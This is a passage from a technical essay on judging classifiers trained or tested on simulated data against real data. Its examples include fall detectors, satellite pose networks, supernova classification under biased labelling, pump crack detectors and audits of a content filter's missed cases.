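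The table can't establish that careful staging worked better than real training data, although it looks that way. With only ten falls, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity of Aziz's detector runs from about 49% to 94%. The recordings also differ. Several of Aziz's patients wore the sensor for nearly 24 hours, probably including a night in bed, whereas Palmerini's group recorded ordinary activity only in the daytime. Aziz's group acknowledges that their detector's advantage over the older ones may come partly from machine learning rather than the staging. Nobody in these studies trained the same classifier on both carelessly and carefully staged data and tested the two versions on the same real falls.

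Palmerini's detector was trained on real falls, but at the usual threshold it still raised a false alarm about every two hours, which the researchers consider unacceptable. Its AUROC of 0.993 would not have revealed this problem.

A detector tested on real falls can also perform worse on new data. Palmerini's group tried a rule-based detector that had a sensitivity of 80% and 0.049 false alarms per hour in its developers' test on real falls. On the new data, its sensitivity was 30% and it raised 0.82 false alarms per hour. That loss is as large as many of the losses between staged and real falls. Palmerini's group cites one commercial device whose sensitivity fell from the manufacturer's 94% on staged falls to 25% on real ones.

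Newer studies still often report only staged tests. In *Energy-Efficient Fall-Detection System Using LoRa and Hybrid Algorithms* (Villa and Casilari, 2025), volunteers performed 60 falls and 60 everyday movements, and the prototype caught 97% of the falls with no false alarms. In *The Impact of the Accelerometer Sampling Rate*, one person wore what appears to be the same kind of prototype for a week of ordinary life. The person never fell, but the device raised 58 false alarms, about eight a day. The second test used a lower acceleration trigger, which accounts for some of the difference. Staged tests of this kind can't give an hourly rate of false alarms, as *Vision–Floor Sensor Fusion for Non-Wearable Indoor Fall Detection* acknowledges about its own scripted trials.

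A system trained on real falls, which combines wearable sensors with wireless beacons around the home, has the most encouraging recent results. *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* reports that it caught 92% of falls with 0.65 false alarms a day. But the data included only 270 seconds of falling, so the 92% figure is uncertain.

### Ranking classifiers

A developer who has to choose between classifiers may need only their order. The best argument for using simulated tests here is "accuracy on the line", the correlation that Miller and colleagues found between models' accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. The points often lay close to a straight line once the researchers had stretched both axes near 0% and 100%. For simulated and real data, the line would be

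Φ⁻¹(real accuracy) = a + b Φ⁻¹(simulated accuracy)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which stretches the accuracy scale. If b is positive, models on the line rank the same on real data as in simulation, whatever the value of a. But their accuracy on real data depends on a, which can't be estimated from simulated data alone. With b = 1 and a = −1, models that score 95% and 90% in simulation would score 74% and 61% on real data. A developer could test a few models on real data to estimate a and b, then predict the real scores of the others from their simulated scores, provided they lie on the same line.

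Tests on simulated data may not stand in for tests on real data. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, by one independent researcher, tested this with networks that estimate a satellite's position and orientation from an image. The networks trained on rendered images from the SPEED+ benchmark, and the real test images were photographs of a mockup, some under diffuse light and some under a harsh lamp that imitates the sun. Across six versions that kept the original settings in the part of the network that extracts image features, a 1-radian reduction in rotation error on rendered images went with a reduction of only about 0.3 radians under diffuse light and 0.1 under harsh light. Tests on rendered images correctly showed that versions with the last stage of this part retrained were better, but those versions did far better on photographs than the trend across the first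 six predicted.

An earlier competition with the same satellite shows that a test on rendered images can rank entries roughly correctly and still put the wrong one first. The ten best entries kept roughly the same order on real images as on rendered ones, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The organisers chose the winner using rendered images, and its error was 40 times as large on real ones. On real images it came third, with more than three times the error of the original runner-up, which came first.

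Simulated tests are especially unreliable for ranking detectors with similar scores. Suppose each detector's real score equals its simulated score plus the same constant and an independent random change with a standard deviation of 3 points. If two detectors are 10 points apart in simulation, the higher-scoring one has a 99% chance of staying ahead on real data. If they are one point apart, its chance is 59%. A high correlation across a wide range of models, such as the one Odunlami's group found, is therefore weak evidence that simulated tests can identify the better of the top two.

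In *Support Vector Machine Classifiers Show High Generalizability in Automatic Fall Detection*, Alizadeh, Bogdan and colleagues (2021) compared three kinds of classifier that performed similarly. They trained the classifiers on the staged falls in SisFall and tested them on 15 real falls.

| Classifier | Accuracy on staged falls | Accuracy on real falls | Specificity on real falls |
|---|---|---|---|
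| Support vector machine | 93% | 96% | 94% |
| Nearest neighbours | 92% | 75% | 74% |
| Random forest | 94% | 60% | 27% |

The random forest scored highest on staged falls and lowest on real ones. The support vector machine scored no lower on real falls than on staged ones, so training on staged falls doesn't always produce a poor detector, but the developer could not have known from the staged test which detector to choose.

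The test on real data has a serious weakness, because its only examples of ordinary activity came from the four seconds before each fall. If the support vector machine wrongly flagged 6% of the 2.5-second windows in a day, it would raise about 86 false alarms an hour. The true rate could be much lower, since most of a day is quieter than the moments before a fall, but this test didn't measure it.

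Simulated tests may be more reliable for classifiers trained on real data, because they can't have learned the simulator's artifacts. In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues tested one small and one large vehicle detector, both trained on real data. They used five real driving videos and computer-generated copies of them, as well as real and rendered views of a Dutch road junction in four combinations of light and weather.

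The large detector did better than the small one in all nine scenes, on both real and simulated images. This supports using simulation to rank detectors, but the test was easy because the two detectors came from the same family and one was much bigger. Scores sometimes differed widely between real and simulated images. In the night scene, the small detector had an average precision of 0.64 on real images and 0.36 on simulated ones.

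The simulated results were also misleading about which conditions hurt the detector. On real images, the small detector did almost as well on a dry night as in daylight, and only rain at night lowered its score much, to 0.53. On simulated images, darkness alone lowered the score, and rain made no further difference. A team that relied on the simulation might have collected more images of dry nights when it needed images of rainy nights.

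Some of the difference came from missing labels in the real test data. In the driving videos, the detectors found many partly hidden cars that human annotators had not marked, and each counted as a false alarm. Test results on real data are only as reliable as the labels, so a developer should inspect some of the disagreements between detector and labels before attributing the difference to the simulator.

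Accuracy on the line also has exceptions. Teney's group found datasets on which the ranking of classifiers reversed. Ranking classifiers on simulated data is a reasonable way to discard clearly bad ones, but the final choice should depend on tests on real data.

### The classifier's own confidence

A model that knows when it might be wrong can ask for help, so a trustworthy measure of confidence would make errors less dangerous. Split conformal calibration is a standard way of producing one. For a target of 90%, it works as follows:

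1. Train the model, and set aside n labelled cases that it has not seen.
2. Run the model on those cases and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors and let q be the k-th smallest, where k is 0.9(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new case, report every answer that lies within q of the model's prediction.

With 1,000 calibration cases, q is the 901st smallest error. If the new case comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined order. The chance that it is no larger than q is therefore at least 901/1,001, or just over 90%. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, because larger errors produce a larger q.

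The method also works for classifiers, where the error can be one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. If q is 0.7, the pump detector reports every label to which it gives a probability of at least 30%. Sometimes it reports both "cracked" and "sound", so the operator knows the result is inconclusive.

The guarantee depends on the new case being exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every order of the cases is equally probable. This doesn't hold if the calibration cases are simulated and the new one is real. The actual coverage is the share of real errors no larger than q, and simulated cases can't show that share.

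The SPEED+ study measured the resulting loss after calibrating the regions on 1,000 rendered images that the networks had not seen. For the versions with a retrained last stage, the regions contained the true orientation in 89% to 91% of other rendered images, but in only 21% to 38% of photographs under diffuse light and 9% to 15% under harsh light. The regions were the same size for photographs as for rendered images, so a user could not have told from the output that the estimates were mostly wrong.

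The less accurate networks had better coverage on photographs, between 53% and 76%, but their regions contained about half of all possible orientations. Coverage is informative only together with the size of the region, so the better coverage was no advantage in practice.

The study covers a single pose-estimation task with a deliberately simple estimator. A classifier might lose much less coverage, but the reason the guarantee failed also applies to classifiers, because it doesn't depend on the type of output.

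Unlabelled photographs helped only a little. Using them to update the statistics the network uses to normalise its inputs reduced the rotation error every time, but coverage rose only to 24–40% under diffuse light and 11–20% under harsh light. Weighting the calibration cases by the density ratio restores the guarantee under covariate shift, but it requires a known ratio and enough overlap between simulated and real images, which this problem lacks.

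A developer can fix the coverage problem directly by calibrating on a fairly small number of labelled real cases. With 100 random cases, the true coverage will usually be within about six points of 90%. But calibration doesn't make the model any better. To reach 90% coverage under harsh light, the regions in the SPEED+ study would have to contain about 78% of all possible orientations, which would make them useless for navigation.

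Average coverage can also hide failures on particular kinds of cases. Even on rendered images, one type of predicted region contained the satellite's true position for 93% of the nearest fifth of targets but only 81% of the farthest fifth. The problem is worse for rare classes. If one pump in 1,000 at a plant has a crack, a detector that always reports "sound" has 99.9% coverage but misses every crack. Calibrating each class separately would prevent this, but it requires labelled recordings from real cracked pumps.

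### Combining many simulated tests with a few real ones

Simulated tests can be useful even when their level is wrong, if the same cases tend to be difficult in simulation and in reality. Suppose that engineers test the detector on n real pumps drawn at random. For each one, they enter its speed, load and condition into the simulator and test the detector on the simulated recording too. They then test it on a large number of further simulated pumps. Let Y be the result on a real recording, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and let X be the result on its simulated counterpart. The estimate of the real error rate is

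estimate = Ȳ − β(X̄ − M)

Ȳ and X̄ are the averages over the n pairs, M is the average over the large simulated set, and β is a constant. If the classifier's error rate is higher on the simulated counterparts than on the large set, the engineers have probably drawn an unusually difficult sample of pumps, so the formula lowers the estimate. Statisticians call X a control variate.

For any fixed β, the estimate is correct on average, however unrealistic the simulator, because X̄ and M have the same expected value and their difference averages to zero. If the large set is big enough for M to be practically exact, the variance is

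[σ_Y² − 2β Cov(X, Y) + β² σ_X²] / n

This is smallest when β = Cov(X, Y)/σ_X². Writing ρ for the correlation between X and Y, the variance is then

(1 − ρ²) σ_Y² / n

With a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the estimate falls to 36% of its value without the simulator, so 100 real tests give as precise an estimate as about 278 would without it. Suppose the detector makes errors on 13 of 100 real recordings and on 12 of their simulated counterparts, while its error rate on the large simulated set is 10%. With β = 0.8, the estimate is 13 − 0.8 × (12 − 10), or 11.4%. If the true error rate is about 10%, the standard error falls from 3 percentage points to 1.8.

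A weaker correlation helps much less. 100 real tests give an estimate as precise as 133 would alone if the correlation is 0.5, and as precise as 110 if it is 0.3. The gain also depends on the size of the simulated set. If the set contains N independent cases, the best achievable factor is 1 − ρ²N/(N + n), so with a correlation of 0.8 and only 1,000 further simulated pumps, 100 real tests are as precise as about 239.

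A correlation of 0.8 is also hard to achieve when each result is either right or wrong. If the error rate is 10% in both places, 82% of the pumps that cause an error in reality must also cause one in simulation. If the real error rate is 20% and the simulated one is 10%, the correlation can't exceed 0.67, even if every simulated error is also a real one. Engineers may do better by using the detector's simulated score as X, since it also distinguishes near misses from easy cases.

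For the method to work, the large simulated set must contain the same mix of speeds, loads and conditions as the real plant. Otherwise X̄ and M have different expected values and the estimate is biased. Engineers will break this rule if they fill the set with situations they find interesting. To estimate sensitivity, they also need pairs from cracked pumps, and a small random sample will contain very few of these.

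The driving videos in Fokkinga and colleagues provide suitable pairs because each real frame has a computer-generated copy. Fall researchers could create pairs by filming people who already wear a sensor and asking volunteers to copy each fall. Aziz's group recorded one fall in the care home on both video and sensors, so this method is possible, though slow.

### What would settle the matter

The real data needed to check a test on simulated data depend on the claim. A fall detector's false-alarm rate is easy to check on real data because the check doesn't require any real falls, so developers have little reason to estimate it from staged data. If the detector raises no false alarms in T hours of ordinary wear, its rate is below about 3/T per hour with 95% confidence. Three weeks of continuous wear without a false alarm would therefore show a rate below about one a week, at least for the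 people who wore it. A short test is much weaker evidence. Aziz's detector raised no false alarms in 28.6 hours with young adults, but there would be a 7% chance of that result even if the true rate were as high as the average for the older people in the study.

Measuring sensitivity takes far more effort. Bagalà's group estimated that recording 100 real falls would take about 100,000 days of monitoring, or about 300 person-years, if people fall once every three years. A reliable simulated test would therefore be most valuable for measuring sensitivity. To check such a test, developers could decide how large a difference they would accept, then run the detector on real cases and their simulated counterparts. If the real and simulated results disagree for one cracked pump in ten, about 150 pairs would be enough to estimate the difference in sensitivity to within 5 percentage points.

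To check a ranking from simulation, developers should test the top few classifiers, plus one or two of a different design, on the same real cases. They should then measure how much worse the classifier that ranked first in simulation does on those cases than the one that does best. A correlation across dozens of models doesn't measure that gap. No simulated test is enough to check a classifier's confidence, but about 400 labelled cases drawn at random from the target distribution would measure a coverage of 90% to within 3 percentage points.

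Agreement in one such check applies only to the classifier, simulator and target that were tested. A new classifier may rely on an artifact that the old one did not use, and performance can also change between real populations, as when the fall detector's sensitivity dropped from 80% on one set of real falls to 30% on another. Developers therefore need to repeat at least a small test on real data whenever they replace the classifier or start using it on a different population.

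## Building training and test sets when the real distribution is partly observed

Even a small test on real data requires cases with reliable labels, and developers can seldom get these for a random sample from the target distribution. A pump plant might have recordings that nobody has labelled, or labels only for the pumps that are easiest to open. It might have recordings only from fault-free pumps, or labels only for pumps that an older detector flagged. A plant that hasn't opened yet has no recordings, only an expected fault rate. These situations differ in what the engineers can estimate and what they have to assume.

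### Real inputs without labels

Engineers can use unlabelled recordings to find inputs that the simulator never produces and, if they assume label shift, to estimate the share of cracked pumps. They can't use these recordings to measure the detector's sensitivity or false-positive rate.

The engineers then have to simulate the training set, with settings that make the simulator's output cover the recordings. For the test set, they should draw a few hundred recordings at random and pay someone to label them before using the recordings for anything else. If an adaptation method has already matched simulated features to those recordings, the detector may do slightly better on them than on new ones, even though the method never used their labels.

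Some astronomers try to sort supernovae, or exploding stars, by type without any labelled examples. *Photometry is all you need* (2026) presents a method that fits a model of how brightness changes over time to each supernova, then treats the fitted values as a mixture of several groups. Astronomers still have to know which type is the most common, which can be hard to judge because the supernovae with confirmed types are not representative of the rest.

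### Labels only where labelling is easy

Astronomers are especially interested in type Ia supernovae, which all reach nearly the same peak luminosity. This lets them work out each supernova's distance from its apparent brightness, and use a large sample to measure how the universe has expanded. To confirm a supernova's type, they spread its light into a spectrum and look for signatures of elements such as silicon. This takes a lot of telescope time, particularly for faint objects, so for most supernovae they have only a light curve, a record of brightness over time through a few colour filters.

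The Supernova Photometric Classification Challenge of 2010 was a competition to classify supernovae from simulated light curves like those of the Dark Energy Survey. Its organisers revealed the types of only those objects that astronomers would probably have observed with a spectrograph. In the corrected version of the data, 51% of the 1,102 labelled objects are type Ia, compared with 23% of the 20,216 unlabelled ones. Type Ia supernovae tend to be brighter than other types, so they are over-represented among objects bright enough for a spectrum.

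Testing on held-out labelled objects doesn't reveal the problem, because they have the same bias as the training set. Richards, Homrighausen and colleagues (2011) tested this way in *Semi-supervised Learning for Photometric Supernova Classification* and measured 95% precision and 87% sensitivity for type Ia supernovae. On the unlabelled objects, whose types were known from the simulation, both figures were 50%.

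The drop from 51% to 23% is better described as covariate shift than as label shift. Rescaling the classifier's outputs to correct for label shift assumes that each class looks the same in both sets, but an unlabelled type Ia supernova is usually fainter than a labelled one and has a noisier light curve. If astronomers choose objects for spectra by brightness and colour alone, and the classifier has both as inputs, then a given light curve is equally likely to be type Ia with or without a label. This fails if astronomers also rely on something the classifier doesn't receive, such as the appearance of the surrounding galaxy.

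### Stratified learning

Weighting by the density ratio is the standard correction for covariate shift, but here a few faint labelled objects would get most of the weight. Autenrieth, van Dyk and colleagues (2021), in *Stratified Learning*, avoid this with the propensity score, which statisticians use to compare treated and untreated patients. In medicine, it is the probability that a patient with given characteristics receives the treatment. Here it is the probability that an object with inputs x has a label:

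e(x) = P(labelled | x)

The score contains the same information as the density ratio. With n_S labelled and n_T unlabelled objects, Bayes' rule gives

p_target(x)/p_source(x) = (n_S/n_T) × (1 − e(x))/e(x)

All objects with the same propensity score therefore have the same density ratio. Within such a group, the target density is a constant multiple of the source density, so labelled and unlabelled objects have the same distribution of inputs. Under covariate shift they also have the same distribution of labels:

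p_target(x, y | e) = p_source(x, y | e)

A classifier trained on the labelled part of the group needs no weights to work on the unlabelled part. Few objects have exactly the same score, so the method groups objects with similar scores:

1. Train a logistic regression to predict whether an object has a label. Autenrieth and colleagues gave it 102 inputs: the object's brightness, its redshift (a measure of distance) and 100 numbers describing the light curve.
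2. Sort all objects by this score and divide them into five strata of equal size. A result from 1968 shows that five are enough to remove at least 90% of the bias for many distributions.
3. In each stratum, train a classifier on the labelled objects and apply it to the unlabelled ones.
4. If a stratum has too few labelled objects, add some from a neighbouring stratum.

The types in the simulated data make it possible to check whether this worked.

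| Stratum | Labelled objects | Type Ia among them | Unlabelled objects | Type Ia among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest scores) | 958 | 54% | 3,306 | 54% |
| 2 | 120 | 23% | 4,144 | 22% |
| 3 to 5 | 24 | 50% | 12,766 | 14% |

The share of type Ia differs by 28 points overall between labelled and unlabelled objects, but it is nearly the same in the first two strata. The last row shows the method's limit, since about 63% of the unlabelled objects are in strata with only 24 labelled ones. To get more training data, the researchers added the 120 labelled objects from stratum 2 and trained on 144, so for most unlabelled supernovae the method was extrapolating from somewhat brighter ones. It still worked well, perhaps because the training set excluded the very bright objects of stratum 1.

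Astronomers with a real survey couldn't fill in the last column, but they could compare the classifier's predictions for unlabelled objects with the known types of labelled ones. In stratum 1, 54% of the labelled objects were type Ia, and the classifier predicted that type for 56% of the unlabelled ones. In stratum 2 the figures were 23% and 25%. An earlier method that calculated the score from redshift and brightness alone gave 82% and 53% in its second stratum, a clear sign that labelled and unlabelled objects still differed. The last three strata contain only 24 labelled objects in total, so the check provides almost no information about them.

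### A hundred representative labels

Another remedy is to get labels for a few typical objects. In *Improved Photometric Classification of Supernovae using Deep Learning*, Moss (2018) trained a neural network on the challenge's labelled objects and then added 100 chosen at random from the whole set. Accuracy on the remaining objects rose from 58.9% to 92.3%.

Those figures come from the original challenge data, which had 1,256 labelled objects. The simulator had mistakenly made type Ia supernovae too bright and the others too faint, so they were easier to tell apart, and Moss thinks the network used this difference. On the corrected data, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 90.5%, which is nearly as large a gain. The initial 57.5% is worse than the roughly 76% that would come from labelling every object as not type Ia. At that accuracy, the network identified 97% of the type Ia supernovae, but only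 about a third of the objects it labelled type Ia were correct.

The table compares the AUROC of both approaches on the corrected data.

| Training set | Random forest (Autenrieth and colleagues) | Neural network (Moss) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled objects, no correction | 0.902 | 0.601 |
| Labelled objects, best density-ratio weights | 0.923 | not tested |
| Labelled objects, stratified | 0.958 | not tested |
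| Labelled objects plus 50 representative ones | not tested | 0.927 |
| Labelled objects plus 100 representative ones | not tested | 0.955 |
| Representative sample of about 1,100 | 0.972 | 0.980 |

The random forest did far better than the network before any correction, so part of the network's large gain came from fixing a weakness the random forest didn't have. Stratification brought the random forest to about the same level without any new labels. But stratification assumes covariate shift, while 100 representative labels also help when that assumption is wrong. Astronomers could instead keep the 100 objects for testing and measure an accuracy of 90% to within about 6 percentage points, but they can't use the same objects for both training and testing.

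Labels for faint objects take more telescope time, but they seem to be worth it. Richards and colleagues compared several ways to use a fixed amount of telescope time. Observing fewer but fainter supernovae raised precision for type Ia from 50% to 72% and sensitivity from 50% to 65%. Carrick, Hook and colleagues (2020), in *Optimising a magnitude-limited spectroscopic training sample for photometric classification of supernovae*, trained four kinds of classifier on simulated objects above a brightness limit. The classifiers' average AUROCs were between 0.55 and 0.63, barely better than chance. Adding a realistic sample of faint objects that larger telescopes could observe raised them to between 0.95 and 0.97.

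*Active learning with RESSPECT* (2020) describes a system that recommends which objects astronomers should observe next to make the training set more useful. Such a system picks unusual or informative objects, so their labels would make a poor test set unless the astronomers recorded the probability of choosing each object and corrected for it.

All of these results come from simulated light curves, and most come from the same challenge. Faint supernovae in these data differ from bright ones only in ways the programmers included. The simulation can also favour particular methods. About half of its type Ia supernovae came from a standard template, SALT2, and Moss finds it unsurprising that a rival method, which fits the same template to each object, did well. The studies are good evidence that a training set of bright objects can ruin a classifier, but a real survey might need many more than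 100 labels to repair the damage.

### How recent surveys handle the problem

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory's ten-year survey is making the problem more urgent. Mitra, Kessler and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Photometric Approach to Type Ia Supernova Cosmology*, expect it to discover nearly a million type Ia supernovae, most of which will never have their spectra taken. They propose classifying supernovae with a neural network and then correcting statistically for other types in the sample, but so far they have tested this method on simulations.

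One response is to collect many more labels. *TiDES* (2025) sets out a plan to take spectra of more than 30,000 supernovae and similar events soon after discovery, partly as a training set for classifiers. The sample, which the plan describes as unbiased, can only be so for objects brighter than the instrument's limit. Carrick and colleagues estimated that limit at magnitude 22.5, while a single Rubin exposure reaches about 24 (higher magnitudes are fainter). Rubin can therefore detect objects about a quarter as bright as the faintest that TiDES can label, and 30,000 labels for brighter objects can't replace a few hundred for these fainter ones.

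Another option is to narrow the target population until nearly all of it can be labelled. *Testing ΛCDM versus dynamical dark energy in one year* (2026) proposes taking spectra of Rubin's supernovae with a second instrument, DESI, and includes a simulation of about 3,000 supernovae within a limited distance. Even intrinsically faint supernovae are bright enough to observe when they are nearby, so a labelled sample could include almost all the supernovae in that range. However, it can't support conclusions about more distant ones.

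In *Photometric classification of supernovae detected by the Zwicky Transient Facility*, Townsend, Nordin and colleagues (2026) instead turn bright labelled supernovae into artificial faint ones. They calculate how each object would look from farther away, dim it accordingly and add noise from a model fitted to the survey's real measurements. To test this, they trained on the brightest 90% of each class and tested on the faintest 10%. Adding the artificial faint objects to the training set raised sensitivity for real faint type Ia supernovae from 90% to 95%.

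When the researchers also dimmed the test objects and added noise, sensitivity rose from 86% to 96%. That test represents the faintest supernovae better, but its noise comes from the same model as the training noise, so the five-point gain on unaltered objects is stronger evidence. But those objects were still bright enough for somebody to take a spectrum, so the classifier's performance on the archive's unlabelled supernovae remains uncertain.

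Other researchers train first on simulations and then on a small real sample. *J-PAS* (2026) does this for a classifier of stars, galaxies and quasars. It uses a small "leak-safe" set of labelled real objects to retrain only the part of the network that turns measurements into features. In *Simulation-Based Pretraining and Domain Adaptation for Astronomical Time Series* (2025), models still did worse on real objects than on simulated ones after retraining on real data. The best model explained 43% of the variation in real redshifts and 58% in simulated ones.

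Astronomers who only want to count supernovae can tolerate some individual errors. *Core-Collapse Supernova Rates in the Dark Energy Survey* (2026), which estimates how often massive stars explode, sets the classifier's threshold so that precision and sensitivity are about equal. False alarms and misses then roughly cancel in the total count. They cancel exactly only when the class mix is the same as in the data used to set the threshold, so the paper also applies a correction factor and uses supernovae with confirmed types as a further check.

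### Real negatives but hardly any positives

A well-run pump plant may have years of recordings from undamaged pumps but only two or three recordings from cracked ones. Combining the real recordings of undamaged pumps with simulated recordings of cracked ones produces a flawed training set. All the positives are simulated and all the negatives are real, so any feature that reveals a recording's origin also reveals its label.

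This is the extreme case of an artifact that marks one class. For example, if real microphones leave a background hiss, no training recording of a cracked pump has it, so the detector will classify every real pump as uncracked, even one that rattles loudly. It will also get a perfect score on a test set built the same way.

Adding simulated recordings of intact pumps to the negatives doesn't solve this, because there are still no real recordings labeled "cracked". The engineers could train only on simulated recordings of both classes, but then the detector would learn nothing about the plant's actual background noise. A better method is to add the simulated sound of a crack to a real recording. ID2T, which inserts synthetic attacks into real network traffic, works this way.

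Inserting a simulated crack can leave a trace, such as a faint click where the sound begins. To keep the detector from using this trace to identify positives, the engineers can use each real recording twice, once with a simulated crack and once with a harmless inserted sound such as a footstep. They then apply the same filtering, volume adjustment and compression to both versions. This makes the background, clicks and compression errors equally common in both classes. Both versions of a recording must go into the same split of the data, or the detector could be tested on recordings used to train it.

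The engineers don't need real cracks to check for remaining marks. They run the crack-insertion software on some sound recordings with the crack's volume set to zero, and insert footsteps into others, also at zero volume. If a second classifier can tell the two groups apart, the software is leaving a trace unrelated to cracks.

Processing can reveal the label even when all the data are real. Townsend and colleagues cut each light curve to a window around its peak, using 300 days for superluminous and type IIn supernovae and 130 days for other types. They acknowledge that the classifier could infer the class from the length of the record, but argue that superluminous and type IIn supernovae really do last longer. That is true, but choosing the window requires a label that astronomers won't have for a new object. Using 300 days for every class would have kept the real differences in duration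 without letting the window length reveal the class.

Identical processing doesn't make the simulated crack realistic, so the engineers still have to assume that real cracks sound like the simulated ones. They can measure the false-positive rate accurately on a random sample of real recordings without cracks. To measure sensitivity they need real cracks, so the few they have are usually more useful in the test set than in the training set.

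### Labels only for what a current filter flagged

Companies often have plenty of labels for cases that an existing filter flagged, because people reviewed them, but none for the rest. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of 1,000,000 messages as harmful, and reviewers find that 600 of the flagged messages are harmful. The filter's precision is 60%, but its sensitivity could be anything from close to zero to 100%, because nobody knows how many of the other 999,000 messages are harmful.

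A random audit of unflagged messages can be used to estimate how many harmful ones the filter missed. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged messages and find that 2 are harmful, that rate of 0.02% implies about 200 missed messages among the 999,000 unflagged. The filter would then have caught 600 of about 800 harmful messages, a sensitivity of about 75%.

The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on just two messages. If harmful messages turn up independently, a count of 2 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 7.2 for the expected count. Scaling up gives 24 to 722 missed messages, which puts the sensitivity between about 45% and 96%. An audit four times as large that found 8 harmful messages would narrow the sensitivity range to between 60% and 87%.

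Reviewers can estimate the number of misses more precisely with the same effort by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 20,000 unflagged messages scored just below the threshold and contain 150 of the 200 missed ones, while the other 979,000 contain 50. Reviewers could read 2,000 from the first group and 8,000 from the second. Each harmful message found in the first group then represents 10 harmful messages, and each one found in the second represents about 122. The standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 141 to about 86. Auditing only the messages near the threshold would be a mistake, because the worst misses are those the filter scored very low.

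Reviewers' errors matter much more in an audit than in ordinary review. If reviewers wrongly judge one in 10,000 harmless messages to be harmful, they will produce one false discovery on average in an audit of this size, which is half the number they found. Several people should therefore check each discovery independently.

Developers often train a new filter on the old one's decisions and treat every unflagged message as harmless. In this example, that would mislabel about 200 harmful messages, all of kinds that the old filter misses. The wrong labels also distort the test. A new filter that caught all 800 harmful messages and flagged 400 harmless ones would have a precision of 67%, but its measured precision under the old labels would be 50%, because the 200 new catches would count as false alarms. Reviewers therefore need to label the messages that only the new filter flags. For training,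 the 400 false alarms are useful as difficult negatives, and ordinary negatives can come from audited messages.

The live trial by Townsend and colleagues had the same limitation. They used an earlier version of their classifier to propose supernovae for observation, and 40 of these got a spectrum. The classifier had correctly identified 17 of the 19 that turned out to be type Ia, so its sensitivity was 89%, and its precision was 81%. But the 89% leaves out type Ia supernovae that the selection process never proposed. The system also gave priority to rarer predicted types, so the precision might differ for an ordinary mix of candidates. Spectra of a few randomly chosen rejected candidates would have made the sensitivity much more informative.

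### The cost of rare positives

Suppose a developer wants to show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of positives. If the true miss rate is 1%, the chance that n independent positives include no miss is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% when

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%, the developer needs about 300 real positives without a single miss. At the same confidence, showing a miss rate below 5% takes 59 positives without a miss, and below 10% takes 29. Ten positives without a miss only show that the rate is below about 26%.

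These are minimum numbers, and a good detector can easily fail the test. If the true miss rate is 0.5%, half the rate the developer wants to rule out, the chance of no misses in 299 positives is 22%. A developer who plans to allow one miss needs about 473 positives.

Finding that many positives by random sampling may be impossible. If 800 messages per million are harmful, reviewers would have to read about 375,000 messages to find 300 harmful ones. Collecting positives from other sources, such as user complaints or routine maintenance, takes less work. As in calibration, the detector must not have influenced which cases were found, and obvious and subtle cases need separate results.

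Simulated positives cost almost nothing, but 300 of them without a miss support the 1% claim only for cracks like the simulator's.

### Summary facts only

Before a plant opens, its engineers may know only that one pump in 1,000 will have a crack and that 30% will run fast. They can match the simulator to these facts by changing its settings or weighting its output. They still have to assume that fast and slow pumps each sound as they do in the simulator, because they can't check this from summary facts.

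As in intrusion detection, the training set can be balanced while the test set keeps the real class mix. *The Dark Energy Survey 5-year photometrically classified type Ia supernovae* (2024) describes a training set of 3.6 million simulated supernovae, half of them type Ia. For testing, the astronomers simulated the whole survey 30 times at the real rates they expected, so about 60% of the supernovae were type Ia. The repeated simulations show how many supernovae of each type to expect and how much the results vary by chance.

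Astronomers can then compare the simulation with whatever they can observe. *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program* (2025), a reanalysis of the same survey, required this before anyone looked at the cosmological results. Comparing the simulated and real distributions of measurements such as brightness, colour and distance had to give a reduced chi-squared between 0.7 and 3.0; chance differences alone would give a value of about 1. Fixing the requirement in advance makes it harder for researchers to adjust the simulation until it gives the result they want. But these checks compare only one or two measurements at a time and don't involve the labels, so a classifier trained on simulated data that passes them all could still learn the wrong rule.

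The astronomers also repeated the analysis with two other classifiers and with two alternative sets of simulated core-collapse supernovae, one of them based on objects that the survey had observed. Changing the training simulations added an uncertainty of 0.010 to the main dark energy parameter, compared with 0.101 from assumptions about dust. The classifier's training data therefore aren't the main concern for this measurement, provided that the alternatives differ from one another as much as they differ from reality.

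Engineers with no recordings can do a similar calculation. If they expect the detector to have a sensitivity of about 90% and a false-positive rate between 0.5% and 2%, its precision at one crack per 1,000 would be between about 4% and 15%. They should report that range as a prediction and collect a real test set as soon as the plant opens.

### An order of work

In all five situations, developers need to make their choices without using the test set. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a detector, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests them on the same 300 real cases. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 93% on average, by luck. The team would pick that version and report an accuracy about three percentage points too high.

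A random test set also contains few examples of rare kinds of case, and none of kinds that haven't appeared yet. Leaving whole kinds out of training and then testing on them gives some idea of how a classifier will handle such cases. Townsend and colleagues left out several unusual types of supernova because there were too few examples, then ran the finished classifier on them. It labelled 62% of the 34 unusual type Ib and Ic supernovae as type Ia, but only 8% of the 134 unusual type II supernovae. The overall accuracy of 95% did not reveal this difference.

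PLAsTiCC, a later classification challenge for the Rubin survey, included such a test by design. Its training set has 14 categories, and its test set has five more, along with objects that are typically much farther away. *An FPCA-enhanced Ensemble Learning Framework for Photometric Identification of Type Ia Supernovae* (2025) mostly trains and tests on different parts of the challenge's test set. That is a reasonable way to find out whether a new set of features can separate the classes, which was the paper's purpose, but it removes the mismatch between training and test data that makes the challenge realistic.

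The following order protects the test set and still makes use of partial information:

1. State the claim that the test has to support, such as "misses fewer than 5% of cracks in this plant", and calculate how many real cases it requires.
2. Draw a random sample of real cases, or a sample with known probabilities, before building or adapting anything. Divide it into a development set and a test set, and keep all recordings of one pump, patient or user on the same side.
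3. Label both sets, with a second check on every positive. Put additional real positives from complaints or maintenance into a separate test set, because they would distort the class mix of the random one.
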